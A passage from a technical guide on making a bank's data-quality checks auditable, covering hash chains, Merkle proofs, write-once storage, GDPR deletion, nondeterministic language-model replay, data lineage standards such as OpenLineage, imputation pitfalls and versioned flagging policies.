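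The sample comes from a demonstration, and BlackRock's production files may contain more. Columns for the run identifier, input hash, code version, configuration version and sign-off would fill most of the gaps. Even with these columns, anyone with write access could edit a row.

### A hash chain

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

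A hash on its own offers little protection, because someone who edits a run record can also replace its hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry i = H(hash of entry i − 1, contents of entry i)

Here H is the hash function. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies this method to records of AI agents and attributes it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

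This example uses a toy hash to keep the arithmetic simple. It adds the previous hash to the night's number of flags, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first night uses 0 as its previous hash.

| Night | Flags | Original hash | Hash if Tuesday's flags become 1,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1,080 | 960 | 960 |
| Tuesday | 1,102 | 294 | 594 |
| Wednesday | 1,065 | 283 | 383 |
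| Thursday | 1,091 | 838 | 538 |

Suppose an administrator changes Tuesday's flag count from 1,102 to 1,002 and nothing else. An assurer who recalculates the chain gets 594 for Tuesday, but the stored hash is 294, so verification fails there. If the administrator replaces Tuesday's hash as well, Tuesday passes and verification fails on Wednesday, where the calculation gives 383 instead of 283. If the administrator also recalculates every later hash, the whole chain passes, and the change can be detected only if somebody else kept a copy of Thursday's original hash, 838.

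With the toy hash, it is easy to hide a change, since adding exactly 1,000 flags to Tuesday's figure would leave every hash the same. There is no known, similarly easy way to hide a change with SHA-256.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, each row has a sequence number as well as its own hash and the previous row's hash. Verification reports the first break and whether its cause is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or a wrong row hash. Deleting a row between two others would therefore leave a detectable gap, but deleting the last row would not, because no row comes after it.

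### Anchoring the latest hash

To detect a complete rewrite or a missing last entry, the bank has to anchor the chain by giving its latest hash to someone its administrators don't control. This could be the external auditor or a time-stamping authority, which signs the hash with the date. The hash is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the loans. In the EU, a timestamp from a qualified provider also gives the anchored records a legal presumption of integrity, according to *Mandato* (2026).

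An anchor's value as evidence depends on who holds it. For example, Amazon's cloud logging service provides hashes for checking its logs, but customers have to trust Amazon as the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. Similarly, a hash that only the bank holds is weak evidence in a dispute between the bank and its supervisor.

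Anchoring protects only entries the bank has already anchored. If the bank sends a hash every morning, an intruder can still rewrite the entries made since the last hash, and can add false entries for as long as the intrusion lasts.

### Proving one record out of 200,000

A single hash of the night's results has a practical drawback. To check one loan against it, the assurer needs the whole file, including the details of every other borrower. A Merkle tree avoids this:

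1. Hash each loan's result separately.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Repeat with the new hashes until only one is left, called the root.

The bank puts the root in the run record. For four loans A, B, C and D, the root is the hash of two joint hashes, one for A and B and the other for C and D. To prove that C's result is in the tree, the bank supplies C's result, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The assurer calculates the root from these and compares it with the recorded one. The hashes supplied with C's result are called an inclusion proof.

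Each step roughly halves the number of hashes, so proofs stay short. A proof for one loan needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, because 200,000 is less than 2¹⁸ (262,144). *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a later tree contains all the entries of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept the root from March could use this proof in December to confirm that nobody had altered the older entries. For a log that has grown from four entries to seven, the proof is a single hash.

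### What a valid chain can't prove

Verification shows that nobody has changed an entry since the bank anchored it, but not that the entry was true. If Khatchadourian's test software had put its logs in a hash chain, the chain would have preserved the wrong temperature settings.

Verifying the chain also does not show that the bank logged every run. An analyst could run the checks three times with different thresholds and record only the run with the fewest flags, and the chain would still be valid.

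*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested how well different checks find missing entries in run records. Two language models completed 48 runs of small reconciliation tasks, and the software recorded each lookup they made. Khatchadourian then deleted either the first lookup or all of them from every record. The incomplete records still agreed perfectly with one another and passed a format check. Comparing them with a list of required lookups exposed the deletions in only 24 runs, because lookups were optional in the rest. Comparing them with a second log, written as each lookup finished, exposed the deletions in all 48. But the same process wrote both logs, so a fault that affected both could still go unnoticed.

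The invented bank can apply the same idea by comparing its run records with the job scheduler's list of runs, preferably in a system that the data-quality team can't edit. It should also write an opening entry before each run starts. An abandoned run then leaves an entry with no result, which somebody has to explain.

### Where to keep the records

Write-once storage prevents changes rather than only revealing them. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes in Amazon's cloud storage. In compliance mode, no user, including the account's most powerful one, can delete or overwrite a locked file or shorten its retention period. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the entire account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock, and the web console requests the override by default when they delete a file. An auditor told that records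 are "locked" should therefore ask which mode the bank uses.

The lock applies to one version of a file. A user can still save a newer version under the same name, or add a marker that makes the file appear deleted. The original survives, but a careless reader may open the wrong version.

Ledger tables are database tables with a built-in hash chain. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* explains that, in its version, the database hashes each transaction and links the results into blocks. One type of table keeps the old value whenever somebody changes a row, while another accepts only new rows. Administrators can still alter the underlying data files directly. Microsoft states that verification will detect such changes, but this depends on keeping the latest hashes where privileged users can't reach them, which is the anchoring problem again.

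A product can also be discontinued while the bank still has to keep the records stored in it. Amazon closed its ledger database, QLDB, on 31 July 2025, according to AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*. Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, notes that the replacement Amazon suggested has no cryptographic verification. Vanhove works for Microsoft, a competitor, but anyone who must keep records for five years or more does risk losing the product that verifies them. The bank should be able to export its entries and hashes in a plain format and verify them without the original product.

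Tables in open formats such as Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg keep their earlier versions, so an analyst can query the loan file as it stood on a past night. This makes replay convenient, but the old versions are weak evidence because an administrator can delete them and routine clean-up jobs do so to save space.

Transparency logs are append-only Merkle trees that outsiders can check. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) reduces this risk by having other parties check the log and add their own signatures.

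| Storage | Cost | What an administrator can do | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Low, but the bank can't delete locked files early to save money | Nothing to locked files in compliance mode, short of deleting the account | Fixed date, a period after an event, or an open-ended legal hold |
| Ledger table | Moderate, as old values accumulate | Tamper with the data files, which verification against outside hashes reveals | As long as the bank keeps the database and can verify it |
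| Versioned data table | Low, but grows with each version kept | Delete old versions | Often short unless the bank changes the clean-up settings |
| Transparency log | High for one firm, as it needs outside checkers | Show different versions to different people, unless those people compare them | Permanent by design |

For the loan file, write-once storage in compliance mode suits the snapshots and detector files. The much smaller run records can go in a ledger table or an ordinary table with a hash chain, with a daily anchor held by the external auditor. A public transparency log would add little because nobody outside the bank has a reason to monitor it.

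### Permanent records and the right to deletion

Some of the 200,000 loans are to private individuals. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank may keep these borrowers' personal data only as long as it needs to, and the borrowers can ask the bank to correct or erase it. The right to erasure has an exception for data that the law requires a firm to keep. But there may be no specific rule that requires the bank to keep every field of a nightly snapshot, so the bank can't assume that the exception covers the whole snapshot.

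The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, dealt with a similar conflict in July. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) strongly discourage storing personal data on a blockchain as plain text. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one firm runs for itself, but the board says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that handles personal data. Slaughter and May stresses in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that technical difficulty doesn't excuse non-compliance.

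The main solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and store only a hash of it inside. An ordinary hash may not be enough, because a field such as days past due has only a few thousand likely values, and anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so no one can guess values this way without the key.

*aiAuthZ* shows how deletion can then work. The system encrypts the sensitive contents of each row and calculates the chain from fingerprints of those contents. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted contents, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain can still be verified, and the outcome of each decision can still be proved.

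The bank could adapt this by encrypting each borrower's data with a separate key before it locks the nightly snapshot. One compliance-mode lock would cover thousands of borrowers whose data the bank may have to delete on different dates, and nobody could shorten that lock. Destroying one borrower's key would make that borrower's data unreadable in every snapshot. Corrections are simpler because the bank can add a new entry that refers to the old one.

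Deleting the key weakens the audit trail because the bank can no longer replay the check on that loan. The stored score and flag are then the only evidence of the result. They may still count as personal data if the bank can link them to the borrower, so they need a retention period too.

### Why a replay can give a different result

The simplest reason a run can't be replayed is that its inputs are missing. A clean-up job may have removed the loan file, or the bank may have kept the file but not the balance history used to calculate the z-scores. Retraining the detector also prevents replay if the new detector file overwrites the old one.

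Software changes are harder to spot. A new library version may draw random numbers in a different order, so the same seed no longer produces the same forest. The bank should therefore store the trained detector as well as the instructions for training it. The old detector may not load in the new version either, so the bank should also keep the whole software environment, for example as a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

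Computer arithmetic can also change a score slightly. Computers round most decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Software that splits a sum across several processors may add the parts in a different order each time. For the isolation forest, this matters only if a loan's score is almost exactly at the threshold. The bank can set a small tolerance in advance and treat any larger difference as a failed replay.

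Rounding matters much more in a language model. The model scores every possible next word, and if the top two are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is selected. Every later word then depends on the new one, so a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because a seed controls only deliberate randomness.

Researchers disagree about the main cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes the variation to rounding errors and to low-level routines that don't always behave identically. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that these routines are usually consistent and that the variation comes from batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reconciles the two accounts by explaining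 that rounding makes the variation possible and changes in the batch trigger it. The invented bank's language-model checker may therefore give different answers about the same loan at 02:15 on a busy server and at noon on a quiet one, even though the bank has changed nothing.

Software that gives the same result for any batch size removes this cause of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a mode for models that a firm runs itself. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, although it slows the model down. A bank that uses a hosted model can't install this software on the provider's servers, and the provider may update or withdraw the model at any time.

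### How consistent language models are in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 16 times in each test condition. The table shows how often the output was identical, character for character, at a temperature of zero.

| Model | Questions about company filings | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
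| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that only small models are consistent enough for regulated work, but the evidence is thin. Sixteen identical results out of 16 are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as 81%, and the study includes only one model of the largest size. It also can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of how its provider runs it. They cite a Thinking Machines test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs on the same input, and they note that software whose results don't depend on batch size achieved exact repetition. This suggests the serving software is at least part of the problem.

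Agents vary in what they do as well as in what they write. In one task in *Replayable Financial Agents*, an agent investigated a data-quality problem and then chose whether to fix the record, quarantine it or send it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, involving a negative trade price, the agent chose quarantine in all three trials, but its records show a call to escalate the problem to a person in only one.

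These percentages depend on the number of trials. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest, three trials will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43%. A vendor that reports 95% agreement should also state how many times it repeated each case.

In July 2026, Khatchadourian tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of each case. This time the measure was the share of runs that matched the most common result. Decisions matched in 94% to 95% of runs, but the full path, including the inputs and outputs of each tool call, matched in only 45% to 52%. The path figure still overstates consistency, because a case scores 33% even when all three paths are completely different.

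In one case, the agent used the same tools in the same order in all three runs but worded a search differently. The search found no earlier cases in one run and an entry covering 50 of them in the other two. All three runs ended in the same decision, so a log of only decisions and tool names would have shown no difference.

All the cases were artificial, and many of the differences may be harmless. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that a decision is correct. In the reconciliation tests, a small model chose "investigate" all three times for a difference of 2,000 cents, although the rule required it to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more.

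### When the stored output has to replace replay

The bank should store the output of every check, but how much it can rely on replay depends on the component.

| Component | What replay should give | What the bank must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Null check | Identical flags | The loan file and the rule |
| Robust z-score | The same scores, apart from rounding | The above, plus each loan's past balances or their median and MAD |
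| Isolation forest | The same scores within a set tolerance | The loan file, the detector file and the software environment |
| Hosted language-model checker | Possibly a different answer | The instructions, the record it read, the full answer, the model version and every tool call with its inputs and results |

For the hosted checker, the stored output is the only evidence of what a reviewer saw that night. The same is true of any check whose inputs the bank has had to delete, or whose model the provider has withdrawn. Replaying the hosted checker can show how stable its answers are, but a different answer doesn't prove that the stored one is false. Measuring stability during the original run is more useful. The bank can run the checker several times on the same loan and send the loan to a person if the answers disagree.

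## Tracing data from source to reported figure

A run record shows what the checks read on a given night and what they flagged, but not where a value came from before it reached the loan file or which reports used it afterwards. Lineage records this history, so if a reviewer finds a wrong risk weight, the bank can trace the fault to its origin to repair it and find the reports that need correcting.

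### Tables, columns and records

| Level | Question it answers | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Which reports could a fault in this table affect? | The capital report reads the loan file | Low |
| Column | Which source fields determine this field? | The risk weight depends on the borrower type | Moderate, as someone or something must analyse every transformation |
| Record | Which loans make up this total? | Loan 48213 counts in the retail row | High where queries combine many records |

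*Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (Dutkiewicz, Misiorek and Wrembel, 2026) adds a lineage level for single values, which matters mostly when the checks change a value.

*LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) distinguishes columns that contribute a value from columns that a query only references, for example to match rows. Suppose the invented bank looks up each risk weight in a table by borrower type. The weight table contributes the value, and the borrower type only selects the row. A tool that follows only contributing columns would trace every risk weight to the weight table and omit the borrower type, which is the field most likely to be wrong when a bank misclassifies its borrowers.

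Record-level lineage adds little overhead as long as each loan keeps its identifier. The overhead becomes large when queries join or total records, because each result then needs a list of the rows used to produce it. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) compares four systems that produce such lists, using 22 standard business queries. On a 1-gigabyte database, the paper's own system completed 19 of the queries and added between 4% and 101% to the average run time, depending on the group of queries. An older system added 8,728% on its slowest group. For one query, the list of source rows exceeded the database's 1-gigabyte limit for a single text value.

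The slowest system in that comparison, ProvSQL, added more than 6,000% overhead on the few queries it could run. But *ProvSQL* (2025), a paper by the system's developers, reports that the overhead is limited and nearly constant for most queries. Each paper's results favour its own system, so a bank should test the systems on its own queries.

There are cheaper options:

- The bank can store, beside each loan, the row of the capital report that the loan feeds. That takes 200,000 short entries a night and avoids attaching a long list to every total.
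- It can work out record-level lineage only when someone asks. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) contrasts systems that capture lineage during a query with one that rewrites the query later, which costs nothing until then. The later method needs the old inputs and code, which the run record already preserves.
- It can track blocks of records. *Cost-based Selection of Provenance Sketches for Data Skipping* (2025) explains that this saves space but returns some records that played no part in the result.

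### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes lineage with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one night's loan file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. For example, a scoring run uses the loan file and generates flags. An agent, such as the service account that starts the run on behalf of the data-quality team, bears responsibility. A lineage record can also include the plan an agent followed, which for the detector would be the policy version.

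Monday's loan file and Tuesday's are separate entities, as are the versions of a loan record before and after a correction. Keeping them separate prevents a later correction from changing the history of an earlier report.

A process can use an entity without deriving its result from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Likewise, the job that builds the loan file might read a branch table only to count its rows, so no risk weight would derive from that table.

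### A lineage event for the loan file

OpenLineage is an open standard for the messages, called events, that jobs send about their inputs and outputs. It describes a job, such as building the loan file; a run, which is one execution of that job; and the datasets that the run reads and writes. Add-ons called facets hold extra details. OpenLineage requires one START event per run and one event that marks the run as complete, aborted or failed. If the second event is missing, either the run never finished or the event got lost.

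This is a shortened event for the invented bank:

```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-03-31T01:55:00Z",
  "producer": "urn:example-bank:pipeline:4.2",
  "run": {"runId": "3f0c6a52-8d1e-4b7a-9c35-6e2f1a7d4b90"},
  "job": {"namespace": "capital", "name": "build_loan_file"},
  "inputs": [
    {"namespace": "bank", "name": "ledger"},
    {"namespace": "bank", "name": "weight_table"}
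  ],
  "outputs": [{
    "namespace": "bank", "name": "loan_file",
    "facets": {"columnLineage": {"fields": {
      "risk_weight": {"inputFields": [
        {"namespace": "bank", "name": "weight_table",
         "field": "weight",
         "transformations": [
           {"type": "DIRECT", "subtype": "IDENTITY"}]},
        {"namespace": "bank", "name": "ledger",
         "field": "borrower_type",
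         "transformations": [
           {"type": "INDIRECT", "subtype": "JOIN"}]}
      ]}
    }}}
  }]
}
```

The risk weight here has two sources. The job copies the value directly from the weight table, and the borrower type affects it indirectly by determining which row the job uses. A full event would also contain links to the format's definitions, and the bank could add facets for the policy version and the input file's hash.

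Software that reads lineage events may link every input of a job to every output. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a job that produces one summary from customer data and another from order data. That would give this job four links, but only two are real. The facet avoids this by listing the sources of each output separately.

Names also have to match exactly. In a multi-step job from OpenLineage's *Example Lineage Events*, the first step writes a temporary dataset under one name, and the next step's column lineage refers to it by another. A program that joined those events by name would fail to link the two steps. The bank should catch such breaks by checking that every input field in an event is either a recorded output or a known source.

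### Parsing, recording and declaring

A bank can extract lineage by parsing its code, which covers every path the code could take, including those that run only at year end. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) tested how accurately SQLGlot, an open-source parser for the database language SQL, does this. In 13 projects, they changed one source column at a time, reran the real queries and checked which output columns changed. The parser had found 904 of 958 links between values, a recall of 94.4%, and reported no false ones.

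The test also revealed 225 cases in which a column used to join or group records changed an output. The parser's value lineage excludes these links by design, so it captured none of them. If they were counted as misses, recall would be 904 out of 1,183, or 76%. The borrower type in the loan file is a column of this kind.

Other failures depend on how programmers write their queries. The instruction `SELECT *` requests every column without naming any, so a parser that reads one query alone can't list them. Zhang and colleagues show an existing tool returning wrong columns for this reason. Their own tool first processes the queries that define the missing tables, which solves the problem in their examples, but they give no overall accuracy rate. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) adds that SQLGlot stops at a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, unless it also receives the view's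 definition. SQLGlot also can't access the code inside stored procedures, which are programs kept in the database, so the bank has to supply that code or write the lineage by hand.

Language models can read pipelines that mix several programming languages. In *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested them on 50 production scripts at Microsoft, for which experts had written out the lineage of 1,700 output columns. GPT-4.1 scored 0.42 out of 1 with instructions alone and 0.77 with one worked example that included the reasoning. The scoring was strict, because an answer with the wrong set of source columns got zero. Scores were generally lower on harder scripts. Newer models would probably do better, but the 0.77 score depended on experts preparing examples for the scripts.

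Recording events as jobs run captures what happened, including queries that a program assembled at run time. But it covers only the jobs that send events and the code that ran. The receiving system can also lose detail. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate with OpenLineage*, its service skips the column-level information in any message with more than 1,500 column links. A table with 400 columns and four sources for each has 1,600 links, so an auditor would find only its table-level lineage.

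Manual declaration can cover anything, but it depends on people updating it. It is best for steps that no software can observe.

The three methods work well together. A link that appears in the events but not in the parsed code suggests that the parser couldn't read some of the code. A link that appears only in the code may belong to a step that hasn't run yet, or to a job that sends no events. For critical fields, the bank can repeat Kwok and colleagues' test by changing the borrower type in a test copy, rerunning the pipeline and listing the report cells that change. This test works however complicated the code is, but it finds only the effects of the changes the bank tries.

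### Common gaps

| Gap | Why automatic capture fails | What the bank should record |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | People paste values and edit formulas outside the pipeline | File version, preparer, source of each input and report cell it feeds |
| Manual adjustment | The new figure has no source field | Old and new amounts, reason, approver and end date |
| Vendor feed | The bank's lineage begins when the file arrives | Vendor, file version, delivery time and the vendor's description of its method |
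| Dynamic code | The program writes its query as it runs | The final text of the query, with the run event |
| Stored procedure | The parser sees only the call | The procedure's code or a declared list of inputs and outputs |

Manual adjustments need an end date because they can outlast the fault they correct. Suppose the finance team adds €30 million to risk-weighted assets while engineers repair a faulty feed. If the adjustment stays after the repair, the report counts the €30 million twice. Every loan record will be correct, so the detector can't find the error.

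Dutkiewicz and colleagues trained a neural network on known lineage to predict missing links, and tested it on artificial transformations of a sample database. Its predictions improved when they gave it a richer description of the database. An analyst could use a predicted link to decide where to look, but the bank shouldn't show it to an auditor as established lineage until someone confirms it.

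### Tracing one flagged loan

Suppose the isolation forest flags loan 48213, an €800,000 loan with a risk weight of 75%, because its size and collateral are unusual for a retail borrower. The reviewer traces it backwards:

1. The run identifier on the flag leads to the stored loan file that the detector read.
2. Column lineage gives two sources for the risk weight: the weight table and the borrower type in the ledger.
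3. The weight table correctly assigns 75% to retail borrowers and 100% to companies of this kind.
4. The ledger classifies the borrower as retail, but the loan agreement is with a company. The ledger row came from a branch upload on 3 March.

The fault is in the upload, so the reviewer should check the other loans in it. If the bank changed only the risk weight in the loan file, the next night's run would restore the wrong one from the ledger.

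The forward trace leads to the capital report, where the loan adds €600,000 to risk-weighted assets in the retail row at a 75% risk weight. It should add €800,000 to the corporate row instead. Correcting the error changes both rows and raises total risk-weighted assets by €200,000. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs €16,000 more capital for this loan.

Tracing a wrong figure back to its source is harder when no step reports an error. In one such test case from Kwok and colleagues, an exchange-rate table supplies the previous day's rates, and three steps later a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million.

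In the study, seven AI models tried to find the source of a fault in 64 tasks, each run twice. Some faults caused an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test, while others were silent, like the exchange-rate fault. The models were right 48% of the time on average, and the best was right 69% of the time. They averaged 36% on silent faults and 54% on explicit failures. In 23% of the correct answers about explicit failures, the model had inspected less than half of the reference path from the fault to the symptom. This never happened in a correct answer about a silent fault. The 23% may be slightly too high, because the scoring accepts only one path and a model could trace some faults in other ways. Even so, a bank that uses an AI model for this work should require the path along with the answer, so that a reviewer can check each step.

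### Finding every report to correct

Suppose a vendor's collateral table repeated old property values from 30 March to 1 April. The bank starts with table-level lineage, which lists everything downstream of the table. It then uses column-level lineage to rule out the outputs that don't use the collateral value, and the run records to rule out those that read other nights' data.

| Downstream use | Depends on collateral value | Used the faulty nights | Action |
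|---|---|---|---|
| Capital report for 31 March | Yes | Yes | Recalculate |
| Loan-loss allowance for March | Yes | Yes | Recalculate |
| Board risk report for February | Yes | No | None |
| List of loans by branch | No | Yes | None |
| Detector retrained in April | Yes | Yes | Check the training data |

The length of the list depends on how the bank treats referenced columns. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an online shop wants to change one column in a table of website visits. The column contributes values to three later columns, but later queries also use it to match rows, so the change could affect 12 columns in all. GPT-4o, an older language model, found the three direct effects but missed the columns affected only through matching.

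The bank should begin with the longer list, since leaving out a wrong report is worse than checking a correct one. It can then rerun each output with the corrected table. Outputs that don't change need no correction. The rerun won't cover any spreadsheets or manual adjustments in a report, so the bank has to ask the people who prepared them.

### Values that the checks change

Imputation, or filling in a missing value, creates a new value with its own lineage. The BlackRock system imputes missing values before it runs any checks. Saini and colleagues argue that the checks then receive complete data and function correctly. The system chooses among several methods, including random forests and neural networks, based on the data type and the pattern of missing values.

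Imputation can hide the fault the checks should find. Suppose the invented bank moves 500 seriously overdue loans to a separate collections system, and their days-past-due field in the ledger is then left blank. The imputation method fills each blank with 2 days, which is typical of similar loans. The null check passes because the field is no longer blank. The isolation forest gives the loans low anomaly scores because imputed values are typical by design. The loans then appear as healthy in the capital report.

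Saini and colleagues' system logs the share of missing values, but one of their example rules allows up to 15% of a column to be blank, and the 500 loans are only 0.25% of the file. After imputation, the system also compares values with a model's predictions and flags large differences. This is a weak test of imputed values because they are themselves predictions from much the same data.

Kwok and colleagues measured a similar effect by applying simple patches that filled blanks or removed duplicates without any diagnosis. The best patch restored the expected row counts and totals for 51% of 53 visible faults, but the patches located the cause only about 6% of the time. Filling blanks restored the counts and totals for 64% of the faults in which a query joined tables on the wrong column, even though the query was still wrong.

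For every imputed value, the bank should therefore keep four things:

| Item | Example | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | Blank | To check what arrived and investigate the cause |
| Imputed value | 2 days | To reproduce the figure in the report |
| Method | Median of similar loans, version 3, with its input data | To explain the value and find others like it if the method is faulty |
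| Marker | "Imputed" | To separate estimates from reported data in every later step |

Some imputation methods use random numbers, so the bank may not be able to reproduce an imputed value later. The marker showing that a value was imputed should be stored in the same file as the value, because a separate log is easily lost when someone copies the file. The bank can also use the markers to calculate how much of its risk-weighted assets is based on estimates.

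Likewise, when the pipeline removes a duplicate or a reviewer corrects an error, the bank should keep the removed copy or the old value, along with the reason for the change and its approval. Some storage systems make this easier. According to *Enzyme* (2026), Delta Lake can give each row an identifier that survives updates, and its change feed shows an update as a deletion followed by an insertion, which preserves both values. If the bank reloads the whole file every night, the rows may get new identifiers, so it should use the loan number instead. It also needs to copy the changes into its permanent records before routine clean-up deletes them.

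The safest order is to run the checks on the file as it arrived, fill the gaps, and then run the checks again. The first run finds missing data, and the second tests the data the capital model will use.

### Lineage for the detector's training data

The detector is also trained on data, so its lineage should list the nights that data came from, the records that staff excluded, and any corrected or imputed values. In the BlackRock design, staff or software correct anomalies in the training data before the detector is trained on it. This can stop the detector from learning to treat errors as normal, but it will learn to treat any wrong corrections as normal. Imputed values have a similar effect, because using many of them makes typical values seem more common in the training data than they really are.

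Tools can capture some of this lineage automatically. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (2025) describes one, MLInspect, which adds row-level lineage to data tables in Python, the language many teams use to build detectors.

An isolation forest of 100 trees that each sample 256 records uses at most 25,600 records, so the bank can store their loan numbers and dates with the detector file. If the bank later discovers the faulty collateral values, it can count how many of the affected records were used to train the forest and decide whether to retrain it. The bank should do the same for the calibration set, because a few wrong records there can change which loans it flags.

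## Versioning the policies that decide what is flagged

The isolation forest gives every loan a score, but the bank's policy determines which scores lead to a flag and what happens next. An auditor who has the loan file and the detector also needs the policy that was in force that night to explain the flags.

### What belongs to a policy

| Part of the policy | Example for the loan file | How a change could weaken the control |
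|---|---|---|
| Checks in force | Null check, z-scores, isolation forest, language-model checker | Nothing tests for the errors that a disabled check used to find |
| Thresholds | Flag a loan if its p-value is 0.005 or less | A stricter cut-off misses more errors |
| Severities | A blank risk weight is severe, an unusual balance is a warning | Reviewers leave a downgraded flag until last |
| Stop-or-continue actions | Stop the capital report if more than 1% of risk weights are blank | The report goes out with a known fault |
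| Exceptions and suppressed alerts | Ignore balance jumps on seasonal farm loans until 30 June | An exception without an end date outlasts its reason |
| Reviewer roles | A second person must agree before anyone clears a flag on a loan above €1 million | One person can clear any flag |
| Retraining rules | Retrain monthly and leave out loans with unresolved flags | The detector learns errors as normal |

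Severity and action need separate settings because a serious mismatch doesn't always justify stopping the data. The FFIEC, a council of US banking supervisors, runs "quality" checks on community lending data to flag records that pass the format and validity tests but look statistically unusual, and someone then has to investigate them. Another check compares the number of records a bank declared with the number received, but the bank doesn't have to correct a mismatch before the data is treated as final.

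Exceptions deserve as much attention as thresholds, because exempting one product code could remove 15,000 loans from a check without changing its threshold. When an alert is suppressed, the check still flags the loan but reviewers never see the flag. Each exception or suppression should have a scope, a reason, an owner and an end date, and the run record should give the number of loans affected. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) expects similar discipline for manual adjustments to a model's output, including criteria for removing them. It also asks firms to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same problem point to a flaw in the model. If the bank renews the farm-loan exception every year, the balance check probably needs a seasonal comparison instead.

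### Separate versions for detector, code and policy

Data scientists retrain the forest, engineers release code, and control owners change the policy. If the bank used one version number for all three, an assurer could see that version 27 flagged fewer loans than version 26, but not whether the cause was a new forest, a corrected bug or a stricter threshold.

The code, detector and policy versions still have to be compatible. Retraining shifts the forest's raw scores, so a cut-off of 0.62 might flag 1,000 loans with one forest and 3,000 with the next. Cut-offs on p-values carry over better. If the bank rescores its calibration set with the new forest, a p-value cut-off of 0.005 should still flag about 0.5% of good loans, though recall may rise or fall. The bank should therefore version the calibration scores with the detector, and each policy version should name the detector versions it is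 approved for. Every run record lists all three identifiers, for example code 4.2, forest 8 and policy 12. The software should stop a run if nobody has approved that combination.

### Changing thresholds without a software release

The BlackRock design lets staff change a threshold without a software release, which is useful when a problem needs an urgent fix overnight. If a vendor starts sending collateral values in thousands and a check flags 60,000 loans, staff can suspend that check for that feed within minutes, whereas a new software release might take days.

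The same access lets someone raise a threshold the night before a filing because reviewers can't clear all the flags in time. Saini and colleagues keep thresholds in the same file as input and output paths and email settings, so an employee who needs to correct an email address may also be able to weaken a check. Another setting determines whether a breach stops the pipeline. The paper describes no approval step for edits to any of these settings.

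A bank can keep policy changes fast by separating permission to load a policy from permission to approve one. The software still reads the policy when a run starts, but accepts only a file whose hash matches an entry in a register of approved versions. File paths and email addresses go in a separate file. This also suits rules that require controlled changes to detection settings, such as New York's Part 504.

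### A procedure for changes

1. Someone proposes the change in writing. For changes to systems, the European Union's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), one of DORA's technical standards, requires firms to document the purpose, scope, timeline, expected outcomes and fall-back procedure. The same headings work for a threshold.
2. The proposer compares the old and new versions on past data.
3. Both versions run in parallel for, say, ten nights that include a month-end. Reviewers see only the old version's flags.
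4. A person who neither requested the change nor will carry it out approves or rejects it.
5. The new version takes effect from a stated run, never in the middle of one.
6. The old version stays available, with conditions for restoring it that the approver has agreed in advance.
7. In an emergency, the bank makes the change first and reviews it afterwards.

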